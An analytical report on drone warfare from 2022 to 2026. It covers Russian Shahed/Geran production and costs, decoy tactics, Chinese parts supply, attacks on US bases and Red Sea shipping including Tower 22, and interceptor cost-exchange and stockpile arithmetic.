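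The number of drones needed for a successful strike is harder to establish. The most useful evidence is *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a RUSI paper by Watling and Reynolds based on visits to Ukrainian brigades on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025. It reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Each hit therefore took 2.5 to 5 drones, or roughly $750 to $2,000, which is less than the price of one NATO shell in most cases. Hits usually wounded infantry in the open, but most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. If fewer than half of hits on a tank destroy it, destroying one takes at least 5 to 10 drones, or $1,500 to $4,000 for a vehicle worth millions.

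Watling and Reynolds describe their paper as field notes, not an academic study. Their range of 60 to 80 percent is based on reports from the five brigades and some assault units they visited, which were not a random sample. It also dates from a winter when most FPV drones depended on radio, before both armies began using large numbers of drones guided by fibre-optic cable or onboard systems, which jamming cannot stop.

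Counting hits also leaves out what the drones prevent. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank platoon commander, says tanks will no longer enter an open field because FPV drones would pepper them. His own tank, a T-72 captured from the Russians, stays hidden under netting. A tank that never leaves its shelter appears in no tally of drone strikes, though drones have largely taken it out of the battle. Whether such changes amount to a revolution in warfare is still disputed.

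### From Shahed to Geran

Russia received its first Iranian Shaheds in mid-August 2022. On 13 September Ukrainian troops near Kupiansk, in the north-east, recovered the wreck of one already marked with the Russian name "Geran-2". About two months later a Russian delegation went to Iran and settled the $1.75 billion production deal.

The factory is at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that Russia set up in 2006 to attract Western companies. When those companies left after the invasion, the zone turned to making drones. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), the plan was for workers to start by reassembling 100 drones a month from Iranian kits, then move to airframes made in Russia, with a target of 310 drones a month. In 2023 the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, which belongs to a state arms company, began to build its own version. CSIS finds the Izhevsk drones better made and the Alabuga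 ones more improvised. For instance, when Gerans painted black for night attacks began to appear in November 2023, Izhevsk painted the whole drone, while Alabuga at first painted only the underside.

Estimates of the price of a Shahed range from $20,000 to $375,000, mainly because they measure different things. Leaked documents show what Iran charged, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service interprets the high price as a sign of how urgently Russia needed the drones. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* uses the same leak to give the cost Russia expected once it made the drones itself. Euromaidan Press reports that upgrades had raised the actual cost by April 2024. UNN's *Russia wants to produce over 6,000 "Shaheds" per month* relays an estimate that a Ukrainian intelligence source gave to CNN. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* and Hoffmann's *NATO Must Prepare for Russian Missile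 Swarms* (2026) give outside estimates.

| What the figure measures | Price per drone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's first asking price | $375,000 | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| Iran's price for 2,000 drones | $290,000 | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| Iran's price for 6,000 drones | $193,000 | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| Planned cost of a Russian-made drone | about $48,800 | The War Zone |
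| Cost in April 2024, after upgrades | about $80,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukrainian intelligence source, 2025 | about $70,000 | UNN |
| Outside estimate, 2025 | $20,000–50,000 | CSIS |
| Outside estimate, 2026 | about $50,000 | Hoffmann |

The factory has already been paid for, so the relevant figure for a defender is what Russia spends to build the next drone, somewhere between $20,000 and $80,000. The Kyiv Independent similarly notes that the cost depends on when Russia acquired the drone and what the calculation includes. The uncertainty matters less than it seems, because using a $1 million missile to shoot down a drone is a bad exchange at either end of that range.

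Russia's launches of Shahed-type drones rose slowly at first and then very quickly. They averaged about 130 a week before September 2024 and about 1,100 a week six months later, according to CSIS. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* reports that the rate had settled at roughly 5,000 a month by May 2025. In May 2026 it reached about 7,500, the highest monthly total Welsch gives.

| Period | Launched in a month | Share stopped | Source |
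|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | about 560 (130 a week) | no single figure | CSIS |
| From May 2025 | about 5,000 | 80–85% | CSIS |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | Welsch |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* |

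These rows do not form a consistent series. Welsch counts attacks on civilian targets, while Owl Insight, a newsletter that compiles the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports, covers night attacks. Owl Insight's figures imply about 5,980 launches in October, some 500 fewer than the General Staff's count. All the interception rates come from Ukraine, which has reason to reassure its public and its donors. However, the rates both rise and fall, which would be odd if officials simply invented them.

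The share of Gerans that Ukraine stopped rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent that May, which shows how closely the rate follows the technical contest. CSIS cites what appears to be a Russian technical report that attributes the rise to a new satellite antenna, which joined two four-element units side by side and resisted jamming poorly. The report recommended arranging eight elements in a circle. By January 2025 Gerans carried a circular antenna made in China, though it is uncertain whether they had ever used the faulty one.

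The fall in Ukraine's interception rate in autumn 2026 had a different cause, Russia's shift of much of its production to faster, jet-powered Gerans. In October, Ukraine stopped 66 percent of these and 89 percent of the propeller-driven kind. Launches had dropped over the summer, probably because the factories were changing over. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August that Russia could build about 11,000 long-range drones a month, including decoys and the Izhevsk models.

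A high interception rate can also hide a rise in hits. CSIS counted about 110 hits a week by spring 2025, nearly ten times the previous year's average, although Ukraine was still stopping about nine drones in ten. Hits rose mainly because Russia was sending many more drones.

### Decoys and mixed salvos

Many of the drones in a Russian attack are decoys with no serious warhead. They are cheaper airframes that look like a Geran on radar, and the most common type is the Parodiya. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, about 40 percent, were decoys.

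Decoys use up the defender's scarcest resource. Suppose a city's defences can engage 20 targets before the drones arrive, and every shot hits. If Russia sends 18 strike drones, the defenders stop them all. If it adds 12 decoys that the crews cannot tell from strike drones, the crews engage 20 of the 30 targets at random. On average they destroy 12 strike drones and 8 decoys, and 6 strike drones get through. If the crews can identify the decoys, they can ignore them and stop all 18 strike drones, so identification matters as much as firepower.

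Decoys also distort the statistics. A decoy counts as a success if Ukraine shoots it down, or if it runs out of fuel and the Air Force lists it as neutralised. If a fifth of December's 5,131 drones, about 1,030, had got through and all of those were strike drones, the interception rate would have been 80 percent, but a third of the strike drones would have reached Ukraine's cities.

CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* describes how Russia also uses overlapping flight paths and staggered waves, which spread out the defenders and use up their ammunition sooner, and flies drones higher to exploit gaps in radar coverage. The study credits these methods with raising the hit rate from below 10 percent to nearly 20 percent. The launch sites stretch from Kursk and Bryansk in the north to Krasnodar and occupied Crimea in the south, so defenders cannot concentrate their guns on one approach. Russia also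 began to mount air-to-air missiles on a few Gerans to threaten Ukrainian helicopters, and within four months others were carrying dummy missiles.

The attacks also wear people out. Over the seven months that CSIS examined in *Drone Saturation*, Ukraine never went three full days without a launch. Gun crews have to be on duty every night, and millions of civilians wake to sirens even when no drone comes near them.

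Drones matter most in combination with missiles. A mixed salvo sends drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at the same cities on the same night. Commanders must decide which radar tracks warrant a scarce interceptor, and the drones occupy crews and launchers while faster weapons approach. CSIS argues in *Drone Saturation* that the strain on air defences and civilians matters more than whether any one Shahed hits.

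Drones drain missile defences only where the same launchers, radars or crews handle both drones and missiles. A machine gun on a pickup truck that fires at a Geran does not use up Patriot interceptors. In July 2026 Russia sent 15 percent fewer drones than in June but 376 missiles, the most in any month since 2022. Ukraine stopped 28 percent of the ballistic missiles and 68 percent of the cruise missiles. Welsch attributes these interception rates to a shortage of Patriot interceptors and to steeper missile trajectories, not to drones. He estimates that drones caused about 40 percent of the destruction in 2025 and 28 percent in July 2026, though they made up more than nine-tenths of the weapons launched that month.

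### The Chinese supply of parts

Both armies build their drones largely from Chinese parts. FPV drones came out of the hobby market, where China dominates the supply of electric motors, lithium batteries, small cameras and the circuit boards that keep a drone level. The Geran began as an Iranian drone with Iranian electronics, but each redesign has used more Chinese parts. Izhevsk replaced its Iranian engine, a copy of a German design, with one of two Chinese copies of the same design. Alabuga bought Chinese satellite antennas when its Iranian ones ran out. The modems, the radios that link drones in flight and many of the cameras are also Chinese. Ukrainian military intelligence has identified 200 Chinese-made components in the weapons Russia uses in its bombing campaign, according to CSIS.

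Engines are the hardest part to replace. Russia's jet-powered Gerans use turbojets from the Chinese manufacturer Telefly, according to CSIS. Russia makes about 3,000 of these drones a month, according to a Ukrainian intelligence estimate reported by bne IntelliNews (Aris 2026). Welsch describes Russia's trouble making its own engines as a production bottleneck.

Russia's Izhevsk factory replaced the Iranian flight controller with a simpler Russian one and relied more on Russian antennas, while the Alabuga factory kept importing parts. Having two factories gave Russia some protection against losing any one supplier, but not against losing Chinese supplies.

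Western governments have tried to cut this supply with sanctions. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Xiamen Limbach, a Chinese engine maker, for supplying engines for the Izhevsk drones. Chinese engines kept arriving through intermediaries, some declared as industrial cooling units on shipping papers. The parts are small, legal to sell for civilian use and made by many companies, so a new trading firm can replace a sanctioned one within weeks. CSIS concedes that Western states cannot stop the trade and argues for making it more expensive through investigations and asset freezes. Any added expense has not yet stopped Russia from building thousands of drones a month.

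China's export controls have arguably affected Ukraine and its allies more than Russia. From September 2023 Beijing required licences for some drones and for certain engines, lasers and radio equipment. A year later it extended the rules to infrared cameras and precise motion sensors, and barred the export of any civilian drone for military use. In principle the rules also apply to Russia, but Russian buyers have kept their access to Chinese factories. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences for several rare-earth metals and for magnets containing them, which manufacturers need for small, powerful motors.

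Replacing Chinese parts has been slow and expensive. In 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or software, but the ban did not cover motors or batteries, so American manufacturers could comply and still depend on China for both. The Pentagon's $5,000 price for its first cheap attack drones is more than ten times what an FPV drone costs in Ukraine. Non-Chinese parts account for some of the difference, and small production runs and American wages account for much of the rest.

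Ukraine has moved faster because it has far more orders. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said were built entirely from Ukrainian-made parts. That was a small fraction of one day's national output. "Made in Ukraine" also refers only to the finished part, so a motor wound in Kyiv may still contain Chinese magnets.

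## 2023 to 2025: American bases, the Red Sea and the cost of each interception

Armed groups allied with Iran obtained drones similar to Russia's without having a comparable industry. From October 2023 they launched them at American troops in Iraq, Syria and Jordan, and at ships in the Red Sea. American forces shot down most of these drones, but often with weapons that cost many times as much and took years to replace.

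### How armed groups get drones

The Iraqi militias relied mainly on drones made in Iran, which has been supplying its allies with them since 2004, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. The smallest of the common types, the Shahed-101, carries 18 pounds for up to 870 miles at about 75 miles an hour. The Shahed-136 carries several times as much and flies nearly twice as far. Both fell into a gap in American defences, because they were too big for handheld weapons to stop reliably and too cheap to justify a large missile. Their range let the militias launch from hundreds of miles away, so American troops could rarely find the launch site in time.

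The Houthis also began building drones at home. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* describes a network of contractors and subcontractors who ship weapons, parts and raw materials to Yemen by indirect routes, sometimes on the boats of unwitting traders. UN experts had already found that the Houthis were buying critical components from companies in Europe and Asia through intermediaries, TRENDS MENA reported in the seventh year of Yemen's war. Iran denied arming the Houthis. According to the United Nations, the United States accused Chinese companies at a 2026 Security Council meeting of supplying parts with both civilian and military uses, and Beijing rejected the charge.

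Confidential sources told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2025) that drone specialists from Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, were still advising the Houthis. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, found evidence that the Houthis were trying to power drones with hydrogen fuel cells (*Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones*, 2025). Fuel cells could let a drone carry heavier loads and fly much longer, but nobody has shown that the Houthis' version works.

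The Houthis in turn train others. A Somali detainee who admitted to acting as a go-between told investigators that two Houthi engineers had travelled to Somalia to teach al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate, to make bombs and adapt drones. He also said he had helped nearly 400 Somalis travel to Yemen for military and ideological training. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen concluded that al-Shabaab could fly drones for surveillance and was still trying to develop attack drones. Much of this rests on the detainee's confession, though documents found on him supported it. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen already uses armed drones.

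Groups without state backing still buy hobby drones, as Islamic State did in Mosul. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has dropped improvised bombs from commercial quadcopters on army positions in Mali and Burkina Faso. In Mexico, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has used the same method against rivals, soldiers and villages in Michoacán state. These drones carry little and fly only a few miles, so they threaten a patrol or an outpost more than a distant airbase. Hezbollah's drones are more like the Houthis'. In October 2024 one flew from Lebanon to an army training base near Binyamina, in northern Israel, where no siren sounded before it hit the dining hall and killed four soldiers.

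### The attacks on American bases

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and war began in Gaza, Iranian-backed militias carried out more than 170 attacks on 13 American installations in Iraq, Syria and Jordan, killing three service members and wounding 150. They also fired rockets, mortars and short-range missiles, but they preferred one-way attack drones. At al-Asad airbase in western Iraq, defenders damaged one of the first two drones, but it still struck a hangar.

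The best evidence on how the defences worked comes from Pettyjohn and Campbell's study of a single Army unit, the 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. Between 18 October 2023 and 7 February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones fired at the eight bases it protected, or 81 percent. Most of the soldiers who did this were not air defence specialists. Three of them shot down 28 drones between them.

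Warning time made a large difference. Most of the brigade's radars reached only four miles, which a Shahed-136 covers in about two minutes. KuRFS, a newer radar, reached 12 miles, giving crews about six minutes, and produced far fewer false tracks. Al-Asad had KuRFS radars and fairly flat ground around it, and its defenders intercepted 39 drones in a row. Crews did every step by hand, in 30 seconds to two minutes. Firing one interceptor could take as many as 14 menu choices and clicks in software from the 1990s.

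Jamming did little against drones flying preset routes. The brigade also tried several prototype weapons. These had done well in American tests against easy imitations of Iranian drones, but all of them failed against the real ones. All the successful interceptions came from established guns and missiles, especially the Coyote interceptor.

Coyotes were scarce, since the Army had bought only 172 in 2022 and 203 in 2023, and the brigade moved its supply between bases almost daily to keep all eight covered. That worked because nobody was attacking the aircraft and trucks that carried them, and because the drones usually came one or two at a time. The largest attack was five Shahed-136s, arriving about 15 minutes apart. An 81 percent success rate against such small attacks is impressive for troops without specialist training, but it does not show how the same bases would have coped with 50 drones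 at once.

### The identification problem

Telling friend from foe was as hard at American bases as it is in Ukraine, because the bases also fly drones. At the al-Tanf garrison in southern Syria, the rules in October 2023 required the crew to identify a drone by sight before firing. Identifying the first drone took too long, and it hit the base, but the crew shot down the second. One soldier told Pettyjohn and Campbell that anyone who waited to see the drone on camera would watch it "all the way to the crash".

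The brigade therefore had crews judge an object by whether its position, direction, height and speed fitted a friendly flight, instead of by its appearance. They could treat it as hostile if it was heading for the base at the height and speed of known enemy drones, through airspace where no American aircraft should have been.

This rule saves time, but it depends on accurate information about friendly flights. If a friendly aircraft strays or a crew loses track of it, the crew may shoot it down. The Navy lost a fighter to friendly fire in the Red Sea, even though its crews had far better radars. Crews may also let an enemy drone through if it uses a friendly route. Militants worked out which corridors American aircraft used for landing and sent drones along them.

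### Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small outpost in Jordan, near Syria and Iraq. In January 2024 it housed about 350 troops and supported al-Tanf, 13 miles away. Commanders thought it was a less likely target than the bases in Iraq and Syria. The Washington Post obtained the Army's investigation of what happened there, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's account.

The outpost's only defences against drones were jammers. Four months earlier, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused its request for a system that could shoot drones down. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The outpost had also asked for better radar and did not get it.

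Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 January, the night crew received a warning that local militias had discussed a drone attack on social media. At 5:30 the crew was watching an American surveillance drone return. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the American drone and pointing a powerful camera at it. Nobody had told the troops to take cover when a Shahed-101 hit the living quarters at 5:35. It killed three Army reservists, Sergeants William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett, and wounded more than 70 people.

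Officials first said the crew had probably mistaken the drone for the American one, Good Morning America (2024) reported. The Army's investigators concluded instead that the radar had detected the drone and the crew had failed to assess it. Some of the crew recalled two objects they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. The radars did not classify what they detected. The investigators also thought the militants might have timed the attack to coincide with the landing.

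They put much of the blame on the crew and its leaders, citing poor drills, exhaustion and confusion over who could make decisions. The Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. These failings were serious, but even a crew that made no mistakes would have had almost no way to stop the drone, because the jammers were of little use against a preset route. The crew could still have sounded the alarm. The troops ran barefoot to the bunkers after the explosion, and four minutes' warning would have let many of them reach shelter before it.

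### The Red Sea

In November 2023, the Houthis began attacking ships they linked to Israel, in response to the invasion of Gaza. The Red Sea and the Suez Canal form the main shipping route between Asia and Europe. The International Institute for Strategic Studies counted 315 attacks on ships between 15 November 2023 and the end of 2024, of which 18 percent caused damage, mostly to merchant ships. Attacks peaked in June 2024. The American operation lasted until a ceasefire in May 2025.

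At first the Houthis sent one or two drones at a time, but they later combined drones with other weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen describes attacks in which small boats surrounded a ship while drones targeted it, and anti-ship missiles then struck it. By July 2025 the Houthis had sunk four ships. They did not directly damage any American warship.

Sources differ on how many drones American forces destroyed. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that ships and aircraft shot down 480 between November 2023 and January 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* reports that American and allied forces destroyed more than 325 between January 2024 and early 2025, a little over 200 of them in flight. The shorter period hardly explains such a large difference, so the total is uncertain.

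The Navy's record of its own shots is more precise. By January 2025 its ships had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles, a combined 20 Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles, and 160 shells from their five-inch guns, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. The SM-2 and SM-6 are long-range air defence missiles, the Sea Sparrow has a shorter range, and the SM-3 intercepts ballistic missiles in space. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives prices of about $2 million for an SM-2, $4 million for an SM-6 and $9 million to $28 million for an SM-3. At those prices, the SM-2s and SM-6s alone cost about $560 million. The Navy fired more air defence missiles in 15 months than in the previous 30 years, according to the headline of Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*.

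The Navy did not publish how many of these missiles it fired at drones and how many at Houthi cruise and ballistic missiles, so dividing the total by the number of drones would give a meaningless price per drone. Using an SM-6 is extravagant against a Shahed but reasonable against a ballistic missile.

Ships used expensive missiles on drones partly because of how the Navy fights. A crew engages a threat as far away as it can, with its longest-range weapon, to leave time for another attempt if the first fails. It also usually fires at least two interceptors at each threat, as TWZ's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles* explains. Many engagements lasted only 9 to 20 seconds, according to the commander of the destroyer USS Carney.

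Crews and commanders looked for cheaper methods during the fighting. A sailor on the destroyer USS Mason began experimenting with the ship's five-inch gun against drones. A destroyer carries 600 shells for the gun and can fire 16 to 20 a minute. By the middle of 2024 the Navy was also shooting at drones with Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles, which cost much less than its ship-launched missiles. It loaded some F/A-18 fighters with nine air-to-air missiles each. The Air Force armed its F-16s with the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS), which consists of old unguided 70-millimetre rockets fitted with a kit that steers them towards a laser spot.

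### The cost-exchange ratio

To compare these weapons, the cost-exchange ratio has to include the number of shots as well as their price:

cost-exchange ratio = shots per kill × price per shot ÷ price of the drone

Firing two $2 million SM-2s from a ship at a $35,000 Shahed costs $4 million, about 114 times the price of the drone. Firing two guided rockets from an F-16, at $24,900 each, costs $49,800, or 1.4 times the drone's price. The missiles cost about 80 times as much as the rockets for the same result. Pettyjohn and Campbell list prices in 2025 dollars for most American interceptors, and the table uses them to calculate cost ratios against the same drone.

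| Interceptor | Price per shot | Ratio with two shots per kill |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket (APKWS) | $24,900 | 1.4 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | 7 |
| Hellfire (Longbow version) | $150,000 | 9 |
| Sidewinder (AIM-9X) | $762,000 | 44 |
| AMRAAM, a longer-range air-to-air missile | $1.37 million | 78 |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow | $1.49 million | 85 |
| SM-2 | about $2 million | 114 |
| Patriot (PAC-3) | $4.19 million | 239 |
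| SM-6 | $5.95 million | 340 |

These prices are approximate. The Air Force's chief of staff put the guided rocket at about $35,000, which makes its ratio 2. The guidance kit alone costs $15,000 to $20,000, and some of the lower prices quoted elsewhere leave out the rocket motor and warhead. The SM-6 price is much higher than the $4 million in other accounts, partly because recent purchases include a more capable version. These differences don't change the order of the table. The prices also exclude the cost of flying the F-16 that fires the rocket and of keeping the destroyer that fires the missile on station.

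News reports sometimes compare a $2 million missile with a $2,000 Houthi drone. If a drone costs $2,000, two SM-2s cost 2,000 times as much as the drone, and two guided rockets cost 25 times as much.

The number of missiles used per kill depends on how much time the defender has. If each missile has an 80 percent chance of hitting, firing two at once gives a 96 percent chance of at least one hit and uses 2.08 missiles per kill. Firing one, checking the result, and firing the second only after a miss gives the same chance of success but uses 1.25 missiles per kill. With SM-2s, this lowers the cost ratio from about 119 to 71. A ship with 9 to 20 seconds does not have time to check whether the first shot worked, so better early warning would reduce missile use as well as save lives.

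The ratio of interceptor price to drone price makes the attacker look more efficient than it is, because it counts the price of only one drone and most drones fail. Only 18 percent of the Houthis' attacks on ships caused damage, so they used at least five or six weapons on average for each attack that did.

### When an expensive shot is worth firing

The main objection to the ratio is that it ignores the value of what the shot protects. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* made this argument early in the Red Sea fighting, and American officers have repeated it since. As a rule, a shot is worth firing if

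chance that the shot stops the drone × damage the drone would otherwise do > price of the shot

The expected damage from a drone is the average damage it would do if nobody fired, allowing for the chance that it would miss. A pair of SM-2s costs $4 million and has a 96 percent chance of success, so firing is worthwhile if the expected damage is above about $4.2 million. For a $2 billion destroyer, that threshold is reached when the drone has about a one-in-480 chance of destroying the ship, even without counting the crew.

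The result is less clear for a merchant ship. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* (Shiffer, 2024) uses the example of the tanker Marlin Luanda, which the Houthis hit in January 2024. Shiffer, a US Navy commander then at a NATO air power centre, values the ship and its cargo at about $60 million each. At those values, firing two SM-2s at a drone is justified if the drone has at least about a 3.5 percent chance of destroying both ship and cargo. The Houthis had sunk only two ships in the 315 attacks counted by the end of 2024, or 0.6 percent, and they often used missiles as well as drones. American destroyers were protecting shipping during those attacks, so the risk to an undefended ship was higher. A drone can also start a fire or kill sailors without sinking the ship. Including this harm probably justifies most of the shots, but that has to be argued for each kind of target, not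 from the tanker's price alone.

Shiffer also compares the $17 million that American and British ships spent on interceptors on 9 January 2024, when they stopped 24 drones and missiles, with the cost of closing the Red Sea, which he puts at about $10 billion a day. That is a ratio of 588 to 1 in favour of the interceptors. The comparison is weak because, by his own figures, more than 55 percent of shipping had already diverted around Africa despite the defences. The interceptors protected the ships that still came but did not keep the route open to normal traffic, so he cannot count the whole cost of a closure as money they saved.

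CSIS also notes that a destroyer escorting merchant ships has to defend a wide area, and its cheaper short-range weapons protect little beyond the destroyer itself. It adds that the captain has to sail with the missiles loaded in port. Most of them are there for the worst threat, so an expensive missile may be the only suitable weapon when a cheap drone appears. Relying on guns means letting threats come close. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its last-ditch gun to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship.

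Peter Mitchell, an Army air defence officer, extends the argument to ballistic missiles in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*. Only expensive interceptors can stop these missiles, and he fears that concern about the cost of shooting down drones will lead Congress and the Pentagon to buy too few interceptors. He agrees that firing a Patriot at a $500 drone is unsustainable, and his case for buying expensive interceptors is compatible with using cheap weapons on drones.

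An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) cites the deaths at Tower 22 to argue that air defence should be judged by whether troops survive, not by the cost-exchange ratio. The deaths are a poor example for this argument because the crew had no missile to fire. The Army owned too few of the right systems to give the outpost one. Nobody there held fire because a missile was too expensive, and Tower 22 needed cheaper systems in larger numbers.

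### Magazine depth

A ship cannot easily reload its missile tubes at sea, so each shot leaves it with fewer missiles for later targets. The rule above ignores this because it treats each shot separately. Suppose a destroyer carries 60 air defence missiles and fires two at each target. It can engage 30 targets before it has to leave for port. Twenty Shaheds, worth $700,000 in total, would use up 40 missiles and leave enough for ten more targets. If the next attack includes 15 anti-ship missiles, the ship will have only its guns and jammers to stop five of them.

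The cost of firing a missile is the larger of its price and its value for later use. Suppose that firing two SM-2s at a drone now creates a one-in-twenty chance that the ship will run short later and suffer $500 million in damage. Keeping the pair is worth $25 million, about six times its price. A shot that is justified at the missiles' price may not be justified at this higher cost, especially if the ship has a gun or a cheaper missile that would probably stop the drone.

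Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that the Navy consider changing its order of fire, so that crews save their best missiles for the most dangerous threats and use cheaper, shorter-range weapons on drones. Ukraine already does this out of necessity. Mobile gun crews engage Shaheds first, and Patriots fire at drones only as a last resort to protect critical sites. The risk is that a crew that waits for a drone to come within gun range gives up its chance to try again if it misses. The change makes the most sense against slow drones that arrive alone and the least in a mixed attack.

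A country's stock of interceptors can run low just as a ship's can, but over a longer period. The manufacturer built roughly 125 SM-6s a year, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, and the Navy fired them in the Red Sea at about half that rate. SM-2 production was a bigger weakness. By the magazine's count, the Navy received no new SM-2s between January 2024 and June 2025 to replace the 120 it had fired. The secretary of the Navy described the Navy's stocks as "dangerously low", though the Red Sea alone had not emptied them.

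Factories make these interceptors too slowly to match the rate at which drones arrive. At two interceptors per drone, a year's output of SM-6s would stop about 62 drones, and the 375 Coyotes that the Army bought in 2022 and 2023 would stop fewer than 190. At 5,000 launches a month, Russia sends 62 drones at Ukraine in about nine hours. Using SM-6s against Gerans would make little sense, but the same arithmetic applies to any interceptor made only in the hundreds.

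More money raises production only slowly. Once Congress approves the funds, the Pentagon takes several months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives up to three years later, and the rest of the order takes several more months. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* calculates that new SM-6 orders will take 36 to 39 months to begin arriving, and that the Navy will not regain the stock it had before the 2026 war with Iran until early 2029. The wait for Patriot is longer. The war used about 65 percent of the American stock and left fewer than 1,000 interceptors, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026), and allies and Ukraine are waiting for deliveries from the same factories.

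Destroying the attacker's stock of drones is an alternative to intercepting every one. The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi launch sites and weapons stores in January 2024, and the United States intensified the campaign in March 2025. American commanders reported that within a month drone launches had fallen by 55 percent and ballistic missile launches by 69 percent. In May the United States and the Houthis agreed to a ceasefire.

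The effect of the strikes did not last. Military experts from several countries told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that they had done limited damage to the Houthis' capabilities, because the group still knew how to build weapons and had the money to buy parts. The Houthis sank two more merchant ships in July 2025. In August 2026 they attacked a cargo ship supporting Yemen's government, killing four people, according to The Maritime Executive's *Four Killed as Houthis Attack Egyptian Ship Supporting Yemen’s Government*. On 5 December 2026 the Saudi-led coalition shot down a ballistic missile and a drone headed for Riyadh, which the Houthis now target regularly, according to The New Indian Express' *Saudi-led coalition says downed missile, drone headed for Riyadh* (2026).

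## 2024 to 2026: drones that jamming cannot stop

Western forces had designed much of their counter-drone equipment to break the radio link between a drone and its operator, and that equipment was of little use against the drone that hit Tower 22. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have fielded drones of every size that keep flying, and often keep aiming, after losing the radio link, the satellite signal or both.

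Western drone makers had also relied on the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* cites Skydio as saying that its X2 drone followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio visited Ukraine more than 30 times before it produced the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate by camera.

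### Four ways to fly without a radio link

Each method takes away some of the defender's options but has drawbacks for the attacker. Designers can combine the methods in one drone that flies a preset route, checks its position by camera and uses terminal guidance to reach the target.

| Method | What the defender loses | What still works | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Radio detection and jamming | Radar, cameras, guns, nets | Weight of the cable, whose length also caps the range |
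| Preset route | Radio detection and jamming of the operator's link | Jamming of satellite navigation, and anything that shoots | Only fixed targets |
| Camera-based navigation | Jamming of satellite navigation | Radar, guns, interceptors | Needs stored images and a clear view of the ground |
| Terminal guidance | Jamming close to the target | Jamming earlier in the flight, guns, nets | An extra computer, and errors in poor visibility |

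A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable from a spool as it flies. The cable carries the operator's commands and the drone's video, so there is no radio signal to detect or jam. The picture also stays clear when the drone drops behind a hill that would block radio. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to a larger warhead or battery, and the cable can snag or break. These drones first mattered on a large scale around Kursk in the winter of 2024 to 2025, when Russian crews used them against Ukrainian supply roads.

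The fullest defence that the Congressional Budget Office modelled for an American base has 36 sensors and weapons, but 28 of them rely on radio detection or jamming and would not work against a drone controlled through a cable. The agency says that current systems are less able to detect and affect drones without a radio link, and that countering these drones needs more research.

The oldest method is to give the drone a preset route. Nobody can change the coordinates after launch, so the drone can hit a power station but not a convoy, which will have moved.

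Drones that fly preset routes depend on satellites, a weakness that camera-based navigation addresses. The drone works out where it is by comparing what its camera sees with stored images of the ground, as American Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s. According to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, the equivalent unit in a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, while a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Russia fits one such module to the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, a small winged attack drone. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that computers of this type cost about $100, which is trivial for a Geran but noticeable for an FPV drone that costs $350.

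The method works only where the camera can make out features on the ground. Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera found too few landmarks from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog, low cloud and fresh snow can hide landmarks, and a long-range drone needs up-to-date images of its whole route.

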